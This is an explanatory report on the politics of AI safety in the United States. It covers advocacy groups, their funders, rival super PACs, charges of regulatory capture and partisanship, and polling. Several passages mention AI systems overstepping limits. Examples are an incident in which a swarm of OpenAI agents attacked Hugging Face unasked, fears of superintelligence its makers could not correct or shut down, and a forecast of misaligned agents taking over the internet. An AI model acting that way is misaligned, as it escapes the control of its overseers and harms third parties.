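# Endorsements from unlikely allies and the charges of capture and partisanship against AI safety

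## AI safety advocates, their funders and their opponents

AI safety advocates are people and organisations that press for rules or limits on advanced artificial intelligence because of the severe harm it could do. The rules would fall mainly on frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models. Much of the opposition to the advocates concerns their motives, with critics accusing them of serving the AI companies themselves, a few rich donors, or one political side. Advocates often answer by pointing to unexpected supporters, such as Steve Bannon, a former chief strategist to Donald Trump, and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, who have shared a stage.

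### What the advocates fear and what they ask for

Advocates worry that people will misuse AI and that AI systems may act against everyone's wishes. Anthropic (2026) wrote in a February policy post that people already use AI to automate cyberattacks and may later use it to make weapons, and that powerful systems can take harmful actions that their users neither intend nor control.

The second danger grows as AI systems become more capable. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task, and many advocates fear that its makers could not correct it or switch it off. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* lists more than 700 researchers and public figures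 as signatories. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run the companies that build the systems in question.

The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, warns of more than extinction. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* places addiction, psychological harm to children, autonomous weapons and lost jobs on the same path as "uncontrollable superintelligence". A parent who cares only about how chatbots affect children can therefore support the institute without accepting its view of the far future.

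The demands differ widely in how much they would change. Testing before release would require a company to check a model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at designing a biological weapon, before customers get it. Incident reporting would require the company to tell a public authority when a model causes serious harm or nearly does. Liability would let injured people recover damages from the developer, giving it a financial reason for caution. A ban on superintelligence goes much further because it would stop a line of research altogether, and many people who want testing before release reject such a ban.

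Some of the companies also ask for part of this programme. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) called for mandatory testing of models that pose catastrophic risk, independent evaluation, and government power to slow or block a dangerous release. A firm that asks to be regulated may be sincere, or may expect to gain from the rules, and the request alone is not enough to tell which.

In the United States, the dispute is also about whether the federal government or the states should act. Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called federal preemption. Several states have passed laws that require AI developers to disclose more about their models, but in February 2026 Anthropic saw no federal framework coming soon. Advocates fear that Congress will cancel the state rules and put little or nothing in their place, while their opponents fear that companies will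 have to follow different rules in each state.

### The organisations that press for limits

Much of the money behind AI safety comes from effective altruism, a movement that encourages donors to use evidence and argument, rather than personal attachment, to find the most effective ways of doing good. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded it, as Roytburg (2025) recounts in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Some of its members adopted longtermism, the view that preventing catastrophes that would cut off humanity's future should take priority over more immediate causes. Rogue AI is among their top concerns, along with pandemics and nuclear war. The movement's reputation suffered in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest benefactors and was later convicted of fraud.

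The largest funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said the couple had given more than $4 billion through it, to causes including malaria vaccines, housing reform and farm animal welfare. It chooses causes by how important they are, how little money they already attract, and how much more money could achieve. It began funding AI safety in 2015, reasoning that companies in a race benefit immediately from new capabilities, while the risks are distant and fall largely on other people.

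One recipient was the Center for AI Safety, which the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks directs. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* and the related entries in its grants database record four grants totaling about $12.5 million, the last an "exit grant" in October 2023. Tax filings that Grantable compiled in *Center for AI Safety Inc* also show $333,333 from OpenAI's nonprofit in 2024. Hendrycks has advised Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, since 2023 for a symbolic salary of one dollar and no equity, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a conference biography. These sums are small compared with the Open Philanthropy grants, but they show close ties between the AI safety field and AI companies.

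The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* names Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, as the institute's largest donor by far. Buterin made an unconditional gift in 2021, which InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* values at $665.8 million, and the institute now relies largely on that endowment. It spent about $46 million in 2025, more than half of it on grants to other charities. Musk paid for its first research grants soon after its founding in 2014, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a past donor, sits on its board. Today it refuses money from any AI company, including Musk's, and denies any affiliation with effective altruism, though InfluenceWatch lists Founders Pledge, an effective altruist group, among its past funders. Even so, an accusation that fits the Center for AI Safety may not apply to the Future of Life Institute, so anyone who accuses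 "AI safety" as a whole has to say which organization they mean.

Public First Action works closer to elections, and its structure depends on the difference between super PACs and advocacy nonprofits. A super PAC is a US political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. According to USAFacts's *Super PAC definition*, these committees date from 2010, when a federal appeals court struck down limits on contributions to groups that spend independently of campaigns. Super PACs must name their donors, but advocacy nonprofits under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code need not. When such a nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, voters see the nonprofit's name but not the names of its donors, and Americans call this dark money.

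Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) with three attached super PACs, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. Two former members of Congress founded it, Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican. Stewart also chairs the AI team of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump (*AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team*, 2025). The group wants more openness from AI companies, export controls on AI chips, and no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts something stronger. It had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios's *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, before the second of two large gifts from Anthropic.

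*AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, an article in Transformer, an AI policy publication that is often sympathetic to safety concerns, traced at least $5.5 million from the nonprofit to its super PACs. That money came from donors other than Anthropic, and their names are not public. Jan Leike, who leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, was among the few people who gave to the super PACs directly, and so under their own names. Because the group's first policy aim is transparency for AI companies, the undisclosed donations leave it open to a charge of hypocrisy.

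### The organisations on the other side

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs and nonprofits, began work in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. In its launch statement, which Georgia CEO printed as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the network presents itself as the AI industry's political centre of gravity and promises to support candidates who favour rapid development and oppose those who do not. Four people gave almost all of the $75.5 million that its lead committee had raised by the end of March 2026, according to the federal filings in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million between them. The Brockmans give as individuals,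 and OpenAI says it is staying out of the elections.

The network courts both parties, with one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Its two leaders are Zac Moffatt, who built a Republican campaign firm, and Josh Vlasto, a former press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. In *The AI factions*, a guide to the politics of AI, Kate Gage (2026), who heads the Higher Ground Institute, writes that the network's backers believe AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects established firms and helps China, and that one federal law should preempt state laws. Public First Action, the network's rival, replies that the network talks publicly of a federal standard while privately fighting any regulation.

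Innovation Council Action is closer to the White House. Its public leader is Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff to Trump, and in March 2026 it promised to spend $100 million supporting the president's AI agenda. According to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*, the White House had disliked Leading the Future's support for Democrats, and a loyal alternative seemed to be the solution. None of the money appears in federal election records. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, found a company filing that lists three directors, two of them senior executives at Craft Ventures. Craft is the investment firm of David Sacks, a Trump adviser and one of the most vocal opponents of AI regulation. The firm responded that it is not a donor and that its staff may sit on nonprofit boards in their own time.

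Each camp accuses the other of astroturfing, in which a hidden sponsor organises what looks like a popular movement. Hashim notes that the Midas Project, an AI advocacy group, has compiled evidence suggesting that paid influencers spread some of Innovation Council Action's videos. Sacks attributes American distrust of AI to the money of effective altruist billionaires, and cites the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who calls the network of AI safety groups a "top down" movement. But top-down funding is astroturfing only if the sponsor hides. Open Philanthropy lists its grants in a public database, whereas neither Public First Action nor Innovation Council Action has to name its donors. Sacks's theory also fits poorly with what the public worries about. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which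 are not the fears that the billionaires talk about.

The other common accusation is regulatory capture, in which rules meant to restrain an industry serve firms within it. The legal paper *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the usual explanation. A concentrated industry has more resources than the public and more at stake in each rule, so regulation drifts towards what the industry wants. The drift is stronger where technology changes quickly and companies know more than the officials who oversee them, and AI meets both conditions.

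Capture can mean weak rules that leave a whole industry free, or strict rules that only large firms can afford. Opponents of Leading the Future suspect it of seeking weak rules. Sacks has warned of regulatory capture in the opposite case, when AI companies asked the government to coordinate a slowdown. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the nonpartisan Campaign Legal Center, adds money from Anthropic to money from OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz. It treats the total, more than $180 million, as a single industry's attempt to buy influence, without sorting the companies into good and bad donors.

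### Why motive matters in this dispute

Voters cannot easily check safety advocates' warnings about AI. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no safety record to examine, as there would be for a bridge. Present-day models are easier to study, but checking whether one could help a novice make a pathogen requires access to the model, training in biology and a carefully controlled trial. Even regulators depend on AI companies for much of what they know. Opponents' forecasts, such as the claim that a testing rule would let China take the lead in AI, are no easier to verify.

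People who cannot examine an AI system themselves tend to judge the person making claims about it. They ask what the speaker stands to gain, and whether the speaker would say the same thing if it were false. Adelstein objects that the agreement of some wealthy people that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". That is logically correct, because a donor's motives cannot make a dangerous system safe. But people who cannot examine the system have to rely mostly on testimony, which is weaker evidence when the speaker would have given it whether or not it was true.

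How people interpreted the 2023 extinction statement depended on why they thought Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed it. Some saw the signatures as an admission by the people with the most to lose from alarm. Others saw them as publicity, or as a bid to shape the coming rules.

Funders take into account that people judge policy groups by who funds them. Coefficient Giving has observed that a policy group's sources of money affect its influence, and that right-of-centre groups "benefit from identifiably right-of-center funders". This observation comes from its experience as a grant-maker, not from measurement. Funders therefore have a reason to arrange political variety among supporters, so a mixed list of names does not by itself prove independence.

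Still, few people would believe that a nationalist broadcaster or a socialist senator works for Anthropic or follows Oxford philosophers. If listeners judge AI safety advocates mainly by who supports them, does support from people so far outside those circles change that judgment?

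## The charge that safety advocates serve the AI companies

Critics who say that AI safety serves the AI companies make at least three accusations. Some say that Anthropic and its peers want rules that large firms can afford to follow and newcomers cannot. Others say that warnings of catastrophe are advertising, because they make the technology seem impressive. Still others argue that groups that present themselves as independent depend on money from people close to Anthropic. A reader can accept any one of these accusations and reject the rest. Surprising endorsements are also not equally relevant to each. Steve Bannon's support, for instance, cannot refute the accusation about rules, because whether a rule shuts out small firms depends on its text.

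### Rules that newcomers cannot afford

David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", made the best-known version of the accusation about rules on 14 October 2025. He wrote in a post, quoted in Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025), that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. California had just enacted SB 53, which makes AI developers disclose how they manage severe risks, and The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* links the quarrel to that law. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly back the bill, while OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it". Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, replied that the company would prefer a single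 federal standard and had supported California's law only because Congress had made no progress.

The accusation is true only if Anthropic is using fear to win strict rules, those rules burden small firms more than large ones, the difference is big enough to push start-ups or open-source developers out of the market, and Anthropic wants that outcome. Rules can also favour big companies without anyone planning it, and some critics allege only that. Matthew Petti argues in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that make AI "less transparent and more consolidated". He could be right even if every advocate were sincere, in which case the remedy would be better rules.

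Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Sacks returned to the subject in August 2026. Sacks argued that Anthropic frightens the government into rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which removes competition from start-ups and from open-source models that anyone can download and run. He said an agency for AI would be a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. Models would wait for approval, he argued, while China moved ahead without that constraint.

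Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has favoured exempt firms whose revenue or spending on training is below a set level, and others apply only to the most capable models. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the cost of computing. Kahn agrees with him and points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they obey more rules than the AI companies do and chains find compliance easier. The comparison is slightly too favourable to Amodei, because a restaurant does not need a permit for every new dish, whereas under the regime that Sacks describes a developer would need to wait for a permit for each new model.

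Three pieces of state legislation test the charge better than either man's description. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required safety plans and a way to shut down models that cost more than $100 million to train. If such rules protected large AI companies, those companies should have welcomed them, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, obtained several, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without endorsing it. Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Elon Musk supported it even though it would have bound his own company, xAI. His motive is unclear. He had warned about AI for a decade, but xAI was then only a year old, and a general slowdown might have helped it catch up.

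Under SB 53, only companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must write and publish a safety framework, which is the law's main requirement. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to Kahn, or about 130 times the threshold. A start-up that outgrows the exemption will have the money to publish a safety framework. The claim that Anthropic sought rules that newcomers cannot afford is therefore wrong about these two laws.

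The thresholds do not resolve every worry about competition. Many small firms build on free models from larger companies, and a rule that made Meta, for example, stop releasing such models would hurt those firms even though it didn't apply to them. Start-up investors raised this complaint against SB 1047. Sacks's fear of queues has more substance when applied to Anthropic's later federal proposals, which go well beyond disclosure and would let the government block a release. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models, but whether a bill does so depends on how it is drafted.

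The record does not rule out one narrower version of the accusation. A company that already employs large safety teams pays less to obey a rule requiring them than a rival that has to hire from scratch, so Anthropic might gain an advantage over OpenAI or Google even under a law that exempts every start-up. Tobacco and chemical firms have backed regulation for comparable reasons. The other large AI companies fought SB 1047, and OpenAI's president has put money into Leading the Future, the network that opposes state rules. Their opposition fits this version of the accusation, but they would also have opposed the rules if Anthropic were sincere and the rules were simply expensive.

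### Warnings as advertising

The claim that doom sells rests on the observation that calling a system dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Investors and corporate customers pay for power. A company head can therefore gain by warning of danger, and on this theory would do so whether or not the danger was real.

Some of Anthropic's own texts fit the description. When Anthropic explained its second gift to Public First Action, it supported its case for regulation by saying that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The same statement that warns a legislator may also read as a product announcement to a bank with old software. Quartz similarly wrote that Amodei's long January 2026 essay on AI's dangers also read as "a positioning statement".

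The theory holds only if alarm helps the business, but Gavin Baker, an investor and one of Amodei's sharpest critics, thinks it does the reverse. On the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, he complained that Amodei was feeding the public's dislike of AI and opposition to data centres, and so making business harder for the whole industry. Sacks and Baker can both be right if Anthropic accepts public dislike in exchange for favourable rules. Baker's complaint is harder to reconcile with the idea that the warnings are good publicity. They may impress large customers while repelling the public, but then someone would need evidence that the extra sales outweigh the lost goodwill, which the wording of an essay cannot provide.

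Amodei denies that warnings from AI leaders are the main cause of the public's mistrust, and he does not expect "a glitzy marketing campaign" to cure it. He wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they have not yet delivered the benefits they promised. A chief executive preparing to sell shares gains little from admitting this. The admission is better evidence of his candour than the warnings are, because it does not flatter the product.

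### Groups with Anthropic's allies behind them

Anthropic's political donations are the most visible evidence for the accusation about funding. News reports give two totals for its support of Public First Action because they were published at different times. The company gave $20 million on 12 February 2026. At the end of June, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that it had given nothing more. The group had raised over $80 million by then, so Anthropic had supplied less than a quarter. On 21 July, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation, which Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) describes as additional to the first. That brings the total to $40 million, or at most about 40 percent of what the group had raised.

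Accounts also differ about what the money was for. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) tied the February gift to elections in its headline, but Anthropic said in July that Public First Action may not use either gift to influence any candidate's election. The group does both public education and campaigning. A week after the first gift, its Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to help Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, win a seat in Congress, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). A rival super PAC had already spent $1.1 million attacking Bores. Anthropic's restriction has less effect than it seems to, because $20 million set aside for education frees other donors' money for campaigns.

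Amodei and five employees gave more than $2.2 million directly to the Public First super PAC, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported Amodei's own contribution in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

These gifts prove that Anthropic pays for advocacy, which it does openly. Critics go further and argue that the wider field of watchdogs, researchers and journalists also depends on the company. In the Washington Examiner on 17 September, Crozier (2026) made this case in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, which says that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about AI's harms. The organisations named in this dispute include the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who cover AI,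 and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) calls METR Anthropic's "favored" evaluator.

The fullest statement of the argument is a post on X by the critic Kevin Bass. Bass (2026) begins with Dustin Moskovitz, who put Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures. By Bass's figures, the shares were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about sixteen months later, and now make up most of the foundation's portfolio. Good Ventures supports organisations that fund METR and Tarbell. Bass argues that METR therefore cannot risk harming Anthropic, while Tarbell's journalists spread the fear that creates demand for METR's services. He concludes that METR "is on Anthropic's payroll".

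That conclusion goes further than the steps before it support. Good Ventures' shares in Anthropic give the company no power over the foundation's grants. The timing also counts against the idea that Anthropic's success created the movement, since Coefficient Giving, which distributes the foundation's money, began funding AI safety six years before Anthropic existed. If Bass's figures are right, there is still an ordinary conflict of interest. A foundation with most of its wealth in one company has a reason to want that company to succeed, and a government that appointed METR to inspect Anthropic would want to know about it.

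The charge can also be checked against how the supposed front groups behave. On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety signed a joint declaration called the MisAnthropic Statement. The center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), accuses Anthropic of trading on a reputation for safety while making a "reckless attempt" to build AI that improves itself. A group that depended on the value of Anthropic's shares would have waited or kept quiet. The center is an imperfect test, because its last listed grant from Open Philanthropy was in 2023 and its director advises xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. But if praise for Anthropic proves that a group serves Anthropic, and criticism proves that it serves a rival, nothing the group does could count in its favour.

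Supporters from outside this network can answer only part of the charge. A senator or broadcaster who has never taken money from Good Ventures is a counterexample to the claim that only Anthropic's friends are worried, but their support does not change how METR is funded.

### The calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short letter to the US government. They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this research. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google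 DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

The signatories' mix of employers is evidence against the idea that alarm is a scheme of Anthropic's, because senior scientists at OpenAI, Google and Meta have no reason to help a rival capture its regulator. Some of the comments also don't resemble advertising. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is "locked in a deadly race". The letter is weaker evidence against the suspicion that the large companies want to manage competition together, because a cartel would also ask for a joint slowdown under government protection. It also committed the signatories to little, since they asked for the means to slow down but left open whether anyone should use them.

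Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
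- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support, because the law restricts agreements between competitors.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

*Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that two of Amodei's fiercest competitors supported his call within the same weekend. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it. Sacks responded by asking why companies need permission from Washington to slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presented this as exposing a pretence. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks wanted the companies to slow themselves and ask for nothing in return, with product liability rather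 than an approval regime to keep them careful. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic," referring to the public's concern.

Sacks's question is a good one, but a company's answer doesn't show whether it is sincere. A company that sincerely fears the race would rather see everyone slow down than nobody. Yet slowing down alone may be its worst option, because its rivals would take its customers and the race would continue. A company that wanted a government-approved cartel would have the same preferences. Both would refuse to stop alone and would ask Washington to restrict their rivals too. Liability also has a gap, because courts award damages after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe would exceed what any company could pay.

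### Is a company head's warning a statement against interest?

A statement against interest harms the speaker if others believe it or act on it. People trust such statements more because a liar has little reason to make them. Amodei's call for slower AI development looks like one at first, since he runs an AI company.

Dave Karpf, who has long analyzed the manifestos of technology executives, is unconvinced. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The company was preparing to go public, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters, and was telling investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion. The leading company loses less than its rivals when everyone has to slow down. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".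 If that is true, Anthropic would give up little under the proposal, and Amodei cannot claim credit for making a sacrifice.

Altman's and Musk's support is more informative on this point, because rules that locked in the current ranking of AI companies would leave theirs behind Anthropic. But a company that is behind may welcome a pause to catch up. A better measure of sincerity is what each company gives up before any law requires it.

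Anthropic gave something up when Amodei unilaterally promised outsiders employee-like access, which risks leaks and embarrassment. He then proposed legislation at the end of November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) would have developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already has a 14-day version in place internally, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*. The company has thus accepted between a sixth and a quarter of the delay it wants the law to impose on everyone, which is a real but modest sacrifice. Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture" too.

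Safety researchers attacked the same essay for proposing too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The company and the advocates therefore disagree on the demand that would cost Anthropic the most, which is hard to reconcile with the view that one speaks for the other.

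### Jacob Coxon's resignation and the accusers' own interests

An employee gave a much clearer example of a costly warning. Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic when he resigned on 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei's essay drew its first endorsements. He wrote that both companies were behaving irresponsibly in a race towards self-improving superintelligence. According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he left two months before his stock options would have vested. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached 100 million people within two days.

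Coxon's former colleagues largely agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. This reply was plainly against the company's interest in the months before a share sale. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei saying that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", and notes that Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

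*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. The timing is suggestive, since Amodei's essay came out within the week and benefited from the attention. But Coxon accused Anthropic itself and gave up his options to do so. If the resignation was staged, someone would have had to compensate him secretly for that loss, and the timing is poor evidence that anyone did.

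The accusers have interests as well. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston examined the reaction to Coxon on X. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts, identified dozens of accounts that attacked safety advocates, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine had been in use for some time and spiked directly after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, to Andreessen Horowitz, or to political groups such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. Johnston concludes that the accusation of a funded influence campaign fits the accusers as well as it fits their targets.

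The study has limits, some of which Johnston acknowledges. Critics with no known industry ties also posted heavily, including a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype. One would expect a sudden spike after any story that more than 100 million people had seen, with or without a coordinator. Because Johnston picked accounts for having promoted the attacks, the sample cannot show what share of all the criticism came from people with a stake in the industry. Johnston also founded the Midas Project, an AI advocacy group, and so is a party to the dispute. The analysis does establish that people with a financial stake in AI helped to spread the claim that AI safety is a well-funded campaign. Sacks, a technology investor, is the most prominent of them.

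Defenders of the companies also have an interest in the outcome. When the investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" in October 2025, he disclosed that his firm, Greylock, had invested in it (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). If such an interest disqualified a speaker, almost nobody could take part in this dispute.

### What a bad motive can and cannot discredit

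Pointing to a speaker's interests cannot refute an argument that anyone can check. Anyone can check Sacks's argument that fixed compliance costs weigh more on small firms. It would be equally strong if a socialist made it, and the answer to it is in SB 53's revenue thresholds, regardless of what Craft Ventures owns.

A speaker's interests weaken their testimony but don't necessarily make it worthless. If Amodei's position makes him only somewhat more likely to issue a warning, the warning is still evidence, though weaker. The same reasoning applies to Sacks's prediction that an AI agency would give China the lead.

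Most speeches and essays on AI mix argument with testimony, and an audience can separate the two. In his September essay, Amodei forecasts that a misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Few readers can check this, so how much weight it deserves depends partly on his position as head of Anthropic. The essay also describes the attack on Hugging Face, but readers don't have to take his word for that, because OpenAI, his main competitor, acknowledged it and paused parts of its own training for two weeks.

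## The charge that AI safety belongs to one political side

Political loyalty can weaken testimony in much the same way as money. A Republican who hears warnings about AI only from Democrats has reason to suspect that they would give those warnings anyway, to embarrass a Republican president. But people who call AI safety "partisan" may mean any of four things:

- Most of the advocates are on one political side.
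- Most of their money comes from donors on one side.
- Their policies, or the alarm itself, help one party.
- Only one side's voters agree with them.

Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. Liberals could staff every AI safety group while most conservatives agreed with those groups, and a donor who votes Democratic could fund a campaign for a law that helps Republicans at the next election. Bannon and Sanders appearing together is evidence against the claim that only one side agrees, but it doesn't show who works at the Center for AI Safety or who pays its staff.

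### The politics of the advocates and their donors

The usual evidence about the advocates' politics is a 2024 survey of effective altruists, in which about 70 percent leaned left. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports this figure and adds that the respondents were mostly white, male and highly educated, with an average age of 32. The survey covers the whole movement, so it does not measure the politics of the members who work on AI. Many advocates are not effective altruists, and some, such as Chris Stewart of Public First Action, are Republicans.

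Still, a left-leaning group may be quicker than a conservative one to see regulation as the remedy for a danger. A conservative can reasonably discount the group's judgment about how much to regulate AI, but has less reason to doubt its factual claims when others can test them.

The donors are also politically mixed, although the largest fits the charge. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, is a longtime donor to Democrats. Elon Musk, who paid for the Future of Life Institute's first grants, is now far more popular on the right. Navigator Research, a polling project that advises progressives, found in an early October survey that Republicans who liked Musk outnumbered those who disliked him by 31 points (*Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling*, 2026). Most of Public First Action's donors are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check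 which side they favour.

Recipients do not reliably adopt their donors' politics. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. OpenAI's president is now one of the main donors to Leading the Future, which fights the regulation that many of Open Philanthropy's other grantees want.

### Which party gains

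David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested in September 2026 that the alarm about AI was a coordinated "psyop" tied to election season. A Democratic plan to raise that alarm before the November midterms would have drawn attention to an issue on which the party had no clear lead. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42 percent of voters trusted Republicans more to handle AI and 40 percent trusted Democrats more. The difference was within the margin of error, but AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans were ahead at all.

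Other pollsters found the opposite. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats, and in October Navigator Research put them nine points ahead. In Navigator's survey, 44 percent trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20 percent on immigration. A party could still win votes by taking up the issue, but many voters have not yet decided which party they trust on it.

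Safety rules could also hurt Republicans by slowing the AI boom, which might slow the growth that President Trump wants credit for. But slower growth would hurt whichever party was in power, and Democrats in office have blocked safety rules too, as Gavin Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047.

### What each party's voters want

Three surveys from the first half of 2026 asked Americans about regulation in different ways. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports the answers of 1,330 adult citizens. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) draws on a survey of US adults. *AI Toplines* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that favours regulation, reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters.

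| Survey and dates (2026) | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 17 February–20 March | The government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | Not too much or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 74% | 61% |
| AIPI, 10–11 June | Support a formal safety review of advanced models before release | 64% | 66% |
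| AIPI, 10–11 June | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it | 84% | 83% |
| AIPI, 10–11 June | Prefer a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation | 73% | 56% |

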